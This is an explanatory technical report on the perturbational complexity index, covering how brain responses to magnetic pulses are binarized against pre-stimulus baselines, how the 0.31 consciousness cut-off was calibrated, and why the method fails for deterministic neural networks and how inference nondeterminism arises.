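# Noise baselines and significance thresholds for binarizing evoked responses in deterministic networks

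## What perturbational complexity measures and why it needs a baseline

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a number, in practice between 0 and 1, that neuroscientists use to estimate a person's level of consciousness without asking the person to do anything. They disturb the brain with a brief magnetic pulse, record the electrical activity that follows, turn the recording into a table of ones and zeros, and measure how well the table compresses. The less it compresses, the higher the score. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the index and tested it on 52 people. Some were healthy volunteers, most of whom were tested both awake and either asleep or under anaesthesia, and the rest were patients with severe brain injuries.

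Researchers have since begun to compute similar scores for artificial neural networks, but one step does not carry over. To decide which parts of a brain's response to mark as 1, the experimenter compares them with the brain's spontaneous activity, which fluctuates even without a pulse. A network running on a digital computer has no such fluctuations to use as a baseline.

### From a pulse to a table of ones and zeros

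Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) supplies the pulse. A coil held against the head carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. Its changing magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in a nearby patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neurons there fire and set off others. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, tracks the spread millisecond by millisecond. The electrodes also pick up other signals, so a single pulse gives a poor picture of the evoked response (the activity that the pulse causes). *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large group of specialists, therefore recommends averaging over many pulses, typically more than 100.

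Casali and colleagues recorded from 60 electrodes and analysed the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. They used a model of the head to convert the scalp voltages into currents at many points on the cortex, so each row of their data corresponded to a location in the brain. In this report, a channel is any one recorded element, whether an electrode or a reconstructed cortical source.

For each channel and time step, they then compared the averaged response with the baseline, which is the activity recorded before the pulse. They used a resampling method called the bootstrap to set a significance threshold, the highest value that baseline activity would plausibly produce by itself. They wrote a 1 where the response exceeded the threshold and a 0 elsewhere, which gave a table of channels by time steps called the binary response matrix. Unlike PCI, complexity scores for resting EEG involve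 no such comparison, because there is no pulse. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, a study of the drug psilocybin, computed both kinds of score and found no significant change in PCI under the drug.

### Widespread and varied

The designers of PCI wanted a score that would be high only for a response that is both widespread and varied. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, trace this idea to a hypothesis from the late 1990s that every conscious experience is both integrated (the person has it as a whole) and differentiated (it is one of a vast repertoire of possible experiences). According to the hypothesis, brain activity should show the same two properties.

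A response can score low in two ways. If it stays near the coil, most of the matrix is zeros and there is little to describe. If it spreads everywhere but every region does the same thing, the matrix is full of activity but still compresses well, because one row predicts the rest. Casali and colleagues showed both in one sleeping volunteer. During deep sleep, a pulse of 90 volts per metre produced a short, local response that scored 0.21, and a pulse of 160 volts per metre produced a large wave that kept many regions active for a few hundred milliseconds and scored 0.23. The same person scored 0.51 when awake and stimulated at the weaker intensity. A stronger response therefore does not by itself raise the score, which is a good property for such an index.

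Across the whole study, the scores fell as follows.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, unconscious | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon, unconscious | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, unconscious | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Propofol, light sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
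| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Scores from people known to be unconscious do not overlap with scores from healthy people who are awake. The last row matters most clinically. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but can barely move (the two in the study could communicate only through vertical eye movements). An ordinary bedside examination can miss that these patients are aware because it depends on them responding.

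The index was developed for patients who cannot report anything. Later work, such as *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*, uses 0.31 as the cut-off between the conscious and unconscious ranges. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* applied an empirical cut-off to a separate sample of 24 people with severe brain injuries. Of the 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above it, as did 4 of the 11 patients classed as unresponsive because they showed no behavioural sign of awareness. Those four may be conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have misclassified them. Their behaviour cannot settle which is true.

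PCI is less closely tied to theory than its origin suggests. Integrated information theory, which grew out of the hypothesis just described, identifies the amount of consciousness with a quantity called Φ, which nobody has computed for any real physical system. Barrett and colleagues consider measures such as PCI proxies for the theory's quantities, not approximations to them. They add that the PCI results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably rival theories too. The case for PCI therefore rests mainly on the table above, which shows that it classifies people correctly when there is an independent way to know whether they are conscious.

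### Counting patterns

PCI measures compressibility by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns in a binary string read from start to end. The string is the binary response matrix written out column by column. Starting at the first symbol, the algorithm lengthens a piece for as long as the same sequence also starts at an earlier position in the string, even if the two overlap. When the next symbol makes the piece new, the algorithm ends the piece with that symbol, adds one to the count and starts another piece at the following symbol.

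Take the 16 symbols 0110100111101000. They split like this:

0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 111 · 101000

The first 0 is new because nothing precedes it, and the first 1 is new because only a 0 precedes it. The third piece is 10, since 1 has already occurred but 10 has not. The fourth is 100, since 10 has occurred but 100 has not. The fifth is 111, since 11 has occurred, at the second and third symbols, but 111 has not. The last piece, 101000, is the longest because 10100 has already occurred, at the third to seventh symbols, so the piece is new only once the final 0 is added. The count is the number of pieces, which is 6.

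The string 0101010101010101 has the same length and the same number of ones. After the first 0 and the first 1, every symbol repeats the one two places before it, so the rest forms a single piece and the count is 3. More repetitive strings yield fewer pieces, and the difference grows as strings get longer.

A raw count is no use for comparing recordings, because a longer string contains more pieces whatever its structure. Casali and colleagues therefore divide the count by the value that a random string would approach:

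PCI = c log₂(L) / (L H)

Here c is the Lempel-Ziv count, L is the length of the string (channels multiplied by time steps) and H is the source entropy. If p stands for the active fraction, the share of ones in the matrix, then

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has about 0.47, because a guess of tails is usually right.

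The formula divides by H because a string with mostly zeros or mostly ones compresses well even when it has no structure. Without H, a long random string would score 1 if half its entries were ones but about 0.47 if a tenth were, even though the ones are placed at random in both. Dividing by H brings both strings to 1. Without this correction, a person with a weak response would get a low score merely for having few significant entries. The 2013 paper describes the normalized score as "minimally dependent on the total amount of significant activity", though the choice of threshold can still affect it in other ways. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* includes a check of this normalization on random strings with different proportions of ones, which gave a score of 1.

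The formula applies only to long strings. The two 16-symbol examples both have a source entropy of exactly 1 but would score 1.5 and 0.75, and these scores are meaningless because 16 symbols are too few. The formula also fails if no response passes the threshold, because the matrix then holds only zeros, H is 0, and the formula divides by zero. Casali and colleagues therefore require the pulse to evoke a significant response before computing the index.

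### Networks that repeat themselves

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A forward pass is one complete run of this arithmetic, from the input (an image or a stretch of text) through all the layers to the output.

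A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same input produces the same activations every time. Such a network is called deterministic. This is true even of chatbots that give a different answer each time, because the forward pass produces the same probabilities for the next word and the program then draws a word from them at random. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which can change the last digits of the results, but engineers can usually switch this off, and the variation has little in common with the ongoing activity of a brain.

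An experimenter can easily perturb a network much as TMS perturbs a cortex, by adding a disturbance to the activations of one layer and recording what happens downstream. The units serve as channels. Depending on the network, the successive layers, the successive words of a text, or the steps of a recurrent network can stand in for time.

Some researchers want to use PCI to test theories of consciousness on systems that they can take apart. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents with components modelled on rival theories and included a PCI-style probe to see whether the measure would carry over. It carried over badly. Agents with a shared "workspace", a bottleneck through which information reaches the rest of the system, scored lower than simpler agents, although a naive reading of workspace theory predicts a higher score for the more tightly coupled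 design. Others want a test for machines in general. Niazi (2026), in *Beyond mimicry*, proposes a battery of tests, including an adapted PCI, for digital systems, brain-like hardware and living tissue. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025), which studies brains, ends with the hope that such mathematical measures will supply criteria for or against consciousness in AI systems. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) had earlier suggested a link between PCI and the algorithmic complexity of trained networks.

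Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, note that users, developers and policymakers now also ask whether AI models could have experiences, and that policymakers want structured ways to handle the uncertainty. Their tests perturb a model's prompts and settings, not its activations, so they are not a version of PCI, though they address the same question.

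Computing PCI for a network does not presuppose that the network is conscious. PCI is a property of a response, so one can compute it for any system that responds to a disturbance. Phua states that the agents in the study are not conscious. Interpreting a network's score is harder, because the human cut-off of 0.31 came from people whose state the experimenters knew by other means, and there is no comparable group of networks, some known to be conscious and some known not to be, to calibrate a cut-off for machines.

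The baseline poses a difficulty in computing the score, before anyone interprets it. In the brain, the threshold separates what the pulse caused from what would have happened anyway, and it also sets how large an effect must be to count. Background brain activity can serve both purposes because it varies from moment to moment, and the size of that variation gives a natural unit for judging the size of a response.

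In a deterministic network, isolating the pulse's effect requires no statistics. The experimenter runs the network on the same input with and without the pulse and subtracts one result from the other. Apart from the rounding errors mentioned above, the pulse caused any non-zero difference, however small. This comparison is cleaner than any a neurologist could make in a brain. But the baseline can't be used to set a threshold for binarizing the response, because repeated runs without the pulse give identical activations and their spread is zero. The Lempel-Ziv count needs a binary matrix, so computing PCI for such a network requires either introducing variation from outside or choosing a threshold on other grounds.

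## How brain responses are binarized against pre-stimulus activity

The main text of the 2013 article describes the step from recorded currents to ones and zeros in about one sentence. Casali and colleagues write that they applied a "nonparametric bootstrap-based statistical procedure" to the currents, and they refer readers to a supplement for details. The article itself gives no baseline window, number of resamples or significance level. Several groups that later computed PCI did publish such values, so readers can use their papers to follow the procedure step by step and see where laboratories differ.

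### From repeated pulses to a threshold

The first step is to average over trials. Casali and colleagues delivered roughly 200 pulses or more in a session, and the worked example in their article averages 150 of them. The response remains in the average because it follows every pulse at the same delay, while the background largely cancels because it is at a different point in its fluctuations each time. If the background is unrelated from one trial to the next, its spread in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. A background with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts on a single trial would be reduced to about 0.8 microvolts after 150 trials and about 0.6 after 300.

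The second step is to reconstruct the sources. Casali and colleagues modelled the head as three nested spheres to predict the voltages that a current at any point in the cortex would produce at the electrodes, then worked backwards from the recorded voltages to the currents. Sixty voltages cannot determine the currents at a much larger number of points, because many different patterns of current would produce the same recording. They therefore used the minimum-norm method, which selects the weakest overall pattern that accounts for the data. This blurs neighbouring sources into each other, so the rows of the eventual table are not independent.

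Sources also differ in how strongly their background activity fluctuates. To put them on a common scale, the analyst subtracts each source's pre-stimulus mean from its signal and divides the result by its pre-stimulus standard deviation. For any source, a value of 5 then means five pre-stimulus standard deviations above the pre-stimulus mean.

The bootstrap estimates how large the background alone can get on this scale. Typically, the analyst randomly draws as many pieces of pre-stimulus activity as there were real trials, with replacement (the same piece can come up twice), and averages them. This produces an imitation response that no pulse has influenced. The analyst records the largest absolute value in this response, since current can flow in either direction, and repeats the procedure several hundred times.

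If z_b(x, t) is the rescaled value of channel x at time step t in resample b, the analyst records

M_b = max |z_b(x, t)|, taken over all x and t

and sets the significance threshold T at the (1 − α) quantile of the M values, where α is the significance level. In the real response, an entry becomes 1 if |z(x, t)| exceeds T and 0 otherwise.

Nilsen, Storm and Juel (2024), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?*, mark a source as active when its activity exceeds the 99th percentile of the maximal amplitudes in the resampled baselines (α = 0.01). Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, used 500 resamples and α = 0.05, so 25 of the resamples exceed their threshold. At α = 0.01, only five would exceed it, and the threshold would vary more from one run of the bootstrap to the next.

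### Why the procedure keeps only the largest value

The binary response matrix has many entries, and background activity can be mistaken for a response in any of them. Colombi and colleagues had 60 channels and 100 time steps, so 6,000 entries. If they had tested each entry separately at the 5% level, background activity alone would have set about 300 entries to 1. At the 1% level, it would have set about 60.

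False 1s distort PCI especially badly, because dividing by the source entropy pushes the score of a sparse matrix of randomly scattered 1s towards 1, the top of the scale. A brain that had not responded could then score higher than that of a healthy, awake person.

When the threshold is based on the maximum, the chance that a table of background activity contains any false 1 is α, however many entries it has. This is because if the largest value is below the threshold, every other value is too. This is called controlling the family-wise error rate. At α = 0.01, about 99 out of 100 recordings with no response would give a table with no 1s.

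Under the rule based on the maximum, a real response must be larger to pass the threshold. If all 6,000 entries were independent and normally distributed, a separate test of each entry at the 1% level would require a value of 2.6 baseline standard deviations, whereas the rule based on the maximum would require about 4.8. Entries in a real recording are far from independent, because source reconstruction blurs neighbouring sources and brain activity changes smoothly from one millisecond to the next. The background then has fewer independent chances to produce an extreme value, so the appropriate threshold is lower than 4.8.

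The bootstrap can give that lower value without a formula, but only if the resampling preserves the correlations. Resampling each source separately would destroy the correlation between sources and set the threshold too high. The imitation responses also need as many time steps as the real one. Colombi and colleagues recorded 1,000 milliseconds before the pulse and analysed 500 after it, so a maximum taken over the whole baseline would tend to be larger than one taken over the length of the response.

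Published descriptions do not always specify which entries the maximum covers. The wording in Nilsen and colleagues fits either a single maximum across all sources or a separate maximum for each source over time. With separate maxima, the 1% applies to each row, so a table with 1,000 rows would have false 1s in about ten of them. A figure in Casali and colleagues shows a threshold band around the current of each source. Either method could produce these bands, because a common threshold on the rescaled data also gives each source its own band when converted back to physical units.

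### When a response is too weak to score

PCI is undefined for a matrix with no ones and unreliable for a matrix with very few. The psilocybin study, *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, therefore computed PCI only for matrices with a source entropy above 0.08. According to the paper, these matrices have a larger share of ones than the 1% false-positive rate of its test. This matches the threshold, since a matrix in which 1% of entries are ones has a source entropy of 0.081.

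This reasoning treats the 1% as a share of entries. With a single maximum over the whole table, the 1% is instead the chance of any false entry, so a table of pure background would very rarely reach an active fraction of 1%. The floor is then stricter than necessary, which does no harm.

It is less clear whether the floor was part of the original method. The 2013 article requires only that the pulse evoke a significant response, citing a supplementary figure that plots source entropy and signal-to-noise ratio for every session. The main text gives no minimum. The psilocybin researchers say their procedure was identical to that of Casali and colleagues, so they may have taken the floor from that work.

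Laboratories also screen recordings before they reach this stage. The psilocybin researchers adjusted the coil until the early response measured at least 10 microvolts from peak to peak within 20 trials, and excluded the 3 of 25 participants whose response stayed below that. Nilsen and colleagues aimed for a similar minimum amplitude near the coil and recruited only people in whom the pulse caused little muscle activity. With these checks, a brain whose response cannot be distinguished from background activity gets no score rather than a score of zero.

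### What the baseline has to be like

In *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness Through the Spatiotemporal Complexity*, the doctoral thesis behind the index, Casali (2011) describes the aim of the statistical step as finding activation "produced exclusively by causal interactions in the stimulated circuits". The threshold shows only that activity after the pulse was larger than expected from the activity before it. To infer causation from this, an experimenter has to assume several things about the baseline.

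One assumption is that the baseline is stationary, meaning that its mean and spread do not drift. The bootstrap pools activity from the whole session, and in one condition of Nilsen and colleagues' experiment, 300 pulses took ten minutes. If a participant dozed off halfway through, the pooled baseline would describe neither the waking half nor the sleeping half, and the threshold would be too high for one and too low for the other. Experimenters therefore try to hold the participant's state constant. Casali and colleagues waited for more than five minutes of consolidated deep sleep before beginning the sleeping session. In *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, Bai, Xia and colleagues (2016) followed a single patient and planned to rouse her or suspend the recording if she showed signs of sleepiness.

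The procedure also assumes that activity before the pulse can stand in for what would have happened after it without the pulse. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, because the same moment in a brain does not occur twice. The assumption is reasonable if the effects of the previous pulse have died away. Nilsen and colleagues and the psilocybin researchers left about two seconds between pulses, and Colombi and colleagues left five. Any effect that lasted longer would be counted as spontaneous activity in the baseline.

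The coil also clicks loudly when it discharges, and the brain responds to the sound. That response is absent from the pre-stimulus baseline, so it can pass the threshold even though it has nothing to do with the stimulated patch of cortex. No choice of significance level fixes this, so Nilsen and colleagues and the psilocybin researchers played masking noise made from recordings of the click. Muscle twitches in the scalp cause a similar problem, and Casali and colleagues discarded control recordings that muscle activity had contaminated.

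The pulse leaves an electrical artifact that has to be removed. Nilsen and colleagues cut out the samples from 1 millisecond before the pulse to 10 milliseconds after it and filled the gap with random noise that had the baseline's mean and standard deviation, so the filled stretch looks like background. They began counting 15 milliseconds after the pulse. The psilocybin researchers filled a shorter gap with a mirror image of the preceding 7 milliseconds and began counting at 8 milliseconds.

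The threshold in physical units varies between brain states because baseline activity does, even when each baseline is perfectly stationary. Psilocybin lowered theta and alpha power in the resting EEG. If activity just before each pulse fell in the same way, an evoked current too small to pass the threshold under placebo could have passed it under the drug. Any such effect was too small to change PCI significantly at any of the three stimulated sites. Deep sleep probably raises the threshold, because its large spontaneous slow waves widen the baseline, so a 1 in the binarized response can stand for a larger current during sleep than during waking.

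### Published versions side by side

Colombi and colleagues took the procedure furthest from its original use by applying it to cultured neurons. They grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on an array of electrodes and stimulated them electrically. Because the electrodes sit directly beneath the cells, the researchers did not need source reconstruction. They counted the neurons' electrical discharges (spikes) in 5-millisecond bins and applied the bootstrap to the counts. They used fewer trials, arguing that cultures give a cleaner signal than human recordings do.

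| Study | Channels | Pulses | Baseline | Response window | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casali and colleagues | Cortical sources from 60 electrodes | About 150 averaged in the example | Not in the article | First 300 ms | Bootstrap, level not in the article |
| *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* | Cortical sources from a 64-channel cap | 200 per site | Not given for this step | 8–300 ms | α = 0.01, source entropy above 0.08 |
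| Nilsen and colleagues | Cortical sources from a 64-channel cap | 300 | 300 to 50 ms before the pulse | 15–300 ms | 99th percentile of the resampled maxima |
| Colombi and colleagues | Electrodes under cultured neurons | 120 | 1,000 ms before the pulse | 500 ms | 500 resamples, α = 0.05 |

The three human versions are very similar and produce similar scores. Casali and colleagues found a mean of 0.55 in healthy, awake people. Nilsen and colleagues found 0.55 while participants counted pulses and 0.53 while they performed a demanding memory task, a difference that was not significant.

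### How the cut-off of 0.31 came about

In the 2013 data, healthy people scored at most 0.31 when unconscious and at least 0.44 when awake, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly. The choice of threshold matters for the patients, because the minimally conscious ones scored between 0.32 and 0.49. A threshold of 0.40 would have classified some of them as unconscious.

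Perfect separation in a small sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 24 people in the unconscious group, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, even if the threshold of 0.31 had been fixed beforehand. But 0.31 was the largest value observed, so these data could not test it.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) chose the cut-off using a benchmark population of people who could report whether they had been conscious. They then applied it to patients, who could not give such reports.

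In the benchmark population, every conscious condition scored above the cut-off and every unconscious one below it, so sensitivity and specificity were both 100%. But the cut-off was derived from the same people, so this result mainly shows that a clean dividing line exists. The patients were a harder test. Among those in a minimally conscious state, whose behaviour shows some awareness, sensitivity was 94.7%, so the index missed about one patient in nineteen.

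Nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state scored above the cut-off, in the range of the conscious benchmark conditions. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express. The calibration has no independent evidence to distinguish this from a false-positive rate of 21%, so no error rate can be reported for this group.

### Why the cut-off belongs to one procedure

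Later authors often quote the number by itself. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, for example, describes values below 0.31 as generally indicating unconsciousness. The number is meaningful only with the procedure that produced the scores, because each step above affects which entries become ones.

The number of pulses can change the binarized result even when the brain's response stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 4.8 baseline standard deviations and a source responds at 4 after 150 trials, so it gets a 0. With 300 trials the response is the same size but the background is smaller, so the value rises to about 5.7 and the source gets a 1. A different significance level, baseline window or head model would also change the pattern of ones, and the resulting score could rise or fall.

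Small changes matter near the cut-off, since only 0.01 separates the highest score among the unconscious volunteers from the lowest among the minimally conscious patients. The formula can also vary between papers. As printed, Colombi and colleagues' version uses the natural logarithm of the string length, while Casali and colleagues use the logarithm to base 2. If the code follows the printed formula, every score comes out about 31% lower, and a waking person's 0.44 would become roughly 0.305, just under the cut-off. This does not affect the conclusions of Colombi and colleagues, who compared the same cultures before and after a drug.

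Bai and colleagues show how this can complicate a diagnosis. They computed PCI for a 47-year-old woman with a brain haemorrhage, using 62 electrodes and their own processing steps, and compared the scores with the ranges from 2013. Before treatment she scored 0.28, in the vegetative range, although a bedside examination had found her minimally conscious. She scored 0.30 after one session of repetitive stimulation and 0.37 after twenty, by which time she could follow simple commands.

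The rise fits her recovery, but the initial disagreement is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues point to fluctuations in her behaviour and note that the 2013 boundary rests on only six vegetative and six minimally conscious patients. Another possible explanation is that their processing gives slightly lower scores than the original. We can't check this because they report the evoked responses of five healthy volunteers but not the volunteers' PCI.

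Nilsen and colleagues came closer to such a check. All 12 of their participants were awake, and all 12 scored above 0.31 in both conditions. This is reassuring about how the cut-off classifies awake people, but the experiment had no unconscious participants, so it could not test whether they would score below it. From the same recordings, they also computed three complexity measures on EEG without a pulse and compared them with cut-offs from earlier publications. On one measure, 3 of the 12 participants fell below the published cut-off for consciousness while awake, and on another, 1 did. The researchers suspect that differences in equipment, processing and choice of channels are responsible, and suggest that laboratories may need to calculate new cut-offs from their own data.

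The separation between conscious and unconscious people appears to depend less on the choice of complexity measure than the cut-off does. In his thesis, Casali replaced the Lempel-Ziv count with a measure based on conditional entropy and still found that the healthy volunteers fell into two distinct groups. A new measure can shift all the scores while preserving their order, which makes the old cut-off wrong. The old cut-off is also wrong for the state-transition version of PCI, which does not count patterns in a binary response matrix and has values on a different scale. Anyone who changes the procedure can find a new cut-off only by repeating the calibration by Casarotto and colleagues, which requires people whose state is known from their own reports.

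## What happens to the threshold when the baseline never varies

Suppose an experimenter applies the brain procedure unchanged to a deterministic network. The experimenter runs the network on one input 200 times to collect a baseline, then runs it again with a pulse added. The 200 baseline runs are identical, so the procedure fails at the first step that needs the baseline's spread.

### Division by zero

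If a unit's activation is 0.8372 in all 200 baseline runs, which have no pulse, its baseline mean is 0.8372 and its standard deviation is 0. If the activation is 0.8379 with the pulse, the experimenter rescales it by subtracting the mean, which leaves 0.0007, and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0. For a unit that the pulse does not reach, the calculation is 0 divided by 0.

Most numerical software continues after dividing by zero. Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, 0.0007/0 gives infinity and 0/0 gives NaN ("not a number"). Every rescaled baseline value is 0/0, so the threshold computed from these values is normally NaN too, and testing whether a response exceeds it returns false. The binary response matrix then contains only zeros, however strongly the network responded.

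PCI is undefined for such a matrix, but some clinical software would still print a score. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* set PCI to 0 whenever the source entropy was 0.08 or less, to indicate that the pulse had evoked no significant activity. None of its unresponsive patients fell into this group, but 13 of the 43 vegetative patients in the earlier study by Casarotto and colleagues did. A program with this rule would put the network in the same group as those 13 patients.

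Leaving out the division does not help much. If the experimenter only subtracts the mean, every baseline value is 0, and so is the largest value in every bootstrap resample. The threshold is therefore 0 at any significance level. If the experimenter also leaves out the subtraction, the maximum of every resample is the largest activation anywhere in the undisturbed network. A unit then gets a 1 only if its activation exceeds that value, which has little to do with whether the pulse changed it.

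A recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in at each step, is a partial exception. Its activity can keep changing while its input stays fixed, so the activity before the pulse can have a non-zero spread over time, and the bootstrap will run without an error. But the network would follow the same course in every run, so the spread measures how much its activity ordinarily changes over time, not uncertainty about what would have happened without the pulse.

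### What a threshold of zero marks

The obvious repair is to drop the baseline statistics and subtract the run without the pulse from the run with it, which gives the paired difference:

d(x, t) = a_pulse(x, t) − a_no pulse(x, t)

Since the undisturbed network never varies, the threshold for |d| is 0, and any non-zero difference becomes a 1.

The result is easiest to see in a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has a list of activations for every token. Through an operation called attention, a token's activations can depend on those of earlier tokens in the layer below but, in language models, not on those of later tokens.

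Consider a small transformer with 12 layers and 768 units per layer, reading a text of 20 tokens. The experimenter adds a pulse to all 768 activations of the sixth token at layer 4. Each layer and unit is a channel, and the tokens serve as time steps. Nearly any set of weights will pass on some change, however slight, to every unit that the pulse can reach, so the matrix looks like this:

| | Tokens 1–5 | Token 6 | Tokens 7–20 |
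|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 5–12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layers 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layers below the pulse are computed before it is applied, so they show no change. Tokens before the sixth token cannot use information from that token, so they show no change either. Every other response is binarized to 1.

The active fraction is 0.504, close to the value that maximizes source entropy, but the Lempel-Ziv count for all 184,320 entries is only 5. The first piece is the initial 0, the second ends at the first 1, the third ends where the ones of token 6 give way to zeros, the fourth ends at the start of token 8, and the fifth covers the rest, because the columns repeat. PCI is about 0.0005. An untrained network with random weights would give the same matrix and score as a trained one, because the matrix records which units have a path from the pulse, and the designers fixed those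 paths before training.

Following the brain procedure more closely makes the problem worse. Neuroscientists count only entries after the pulse, which here means keeping only layers 5 to 12 and tokens 6 to 20. All 92,160 of those entries are 1. A matrix of ones has a source entropy of 0, just as a matrix of zeros does, so PCI is undefined. The clinical rule would set it to 0, the score of a patient whose brain did not respond, even though every recorded unit in the network responded.

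Some networks do produce zeros downstream, often because they use ReLU, a function that outputs 0 whenever a unit's weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative both with and without the pulse, the paired difference is exactly 0. Which units are off depends on the input and the learned weights, so the zeros give the matrix some structure that comes from training. But replacing ReLU with a smooth function that is almost never exactly 0 removes this structure, even if the two networks behave nearly alike. A score that changes this much with a minor design choice is a poor measure of complexity.

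### Finding an effect and judging its size

The brain threshold tests both whether the pulse had an effect and whether that effect was large enough to count. These questions are easy to confuse in a brain because background activity limits how well either can be answered.

Averaging over more pulses lowers the baseline noise, so smaller responses pass the threshold. With a single-trial background of 10 microvolts and a threshold of 4.8 baseline standard deviations, as in the earlier examples, the smallest response that passes after 150 pulses is about 3.9 microvolts. A response of 0.1 microvolts would need about 230,000 pulses, which would take more than five days at one every two seconds. Nobody delivers that many, so a response that small gets a 0. With enough pulses, every non-zero response would get a 1, and the matrix for a well-connected brain might fill with ones as the transformer's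 does.

A deterministic network is in effect at that limit from the start, because a single pair of runs is enough to show whether the pulse had an effect. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes the bootstrap as a way to extract the deterministic pattern from the evoked activity. In a deterministic network the whole response is deterministic, so there is no noise to separate it from.

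When the baseline never varies, choosing a threshold means deciding only how large a response must be to count. In the brain procedure, limited recording time makes much of that decision by default, since laboratories that deliver a few hundred pulses to similar brains end up with roughly similar cut-offs. Networks have no such convention, so calling a paired difference of 0.0007 "significant" does not establish that a difference of that size matters.

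The experimenter also loses the common scale for comparing units. Units can differ widely in their ordinary range, so a change of 0.05 may be large for a unit that stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and negligible for one that moves between −50 and 50. Without a baseline standard deviation to divide by, the experimenter has to find both a scale for each unit and a cut-off on that scale. Substitutes for the baseline differ mainly in how they set the scale and the cut-off.

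### How far the assumption of determinism holds

All this assumes that a network always responds to the same input in exactly the same way. But a commercial chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, even with the random choice of words switched off.

Variation arises because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) gives the usual model, in which the computed result of an operation is the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is no larger than the precision of the number format.

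| Format | Stored binary digits | Largest relative rounding error | Step between neighbouring numbers near 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000006 | 0.000002 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.125 |

Many language models run in bfloat16, which covers about the same range of magnitudes as float32 but keeps only two or three decimal digits.

Rounding alone does not make a network random, because the same operations in the same order round the same way. Changing the order can change the result, however. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large networks, splits long sums among its many cores. According to a common explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of addition, and therefore the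 result, can vary between runs.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. The researchers multiplied the same two large bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. They explain that a language model's forward pass typically contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The variation comes from batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. The GPU software divides the sums differently for different batch sizes, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same question can produce slightly different activations at different times.

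To see how much this matters, they asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The researchers then replaced the GPU routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the replacement routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the same approach into a widely used server program.

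Later measurements support this account. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) compared the scores that a model assigned to answer options when it processed questions singly and in batches of eight. Over 225 questions, the median change was 0.25, or two bfloat16 steps, and the largest was 1.75. In a check of 11 questions, the scores did not change when the same batch of eight was repeated. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found identical results on repeated runs within one number format. Switching the software's deterministic mode on or off made no difference, but switching between bfloat16 and float16 changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

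Du and colleagues also explain why two outputs can match for a hundred tokens and then diverge. A tiny change in the scores affects the choice of token only if the two leading candidates are almost tied. In their main example, 59 of 100 prompts gave different outputs in the two formats, and in 30 of those 59 the leading candidates were exactly tied at the point of divergence.

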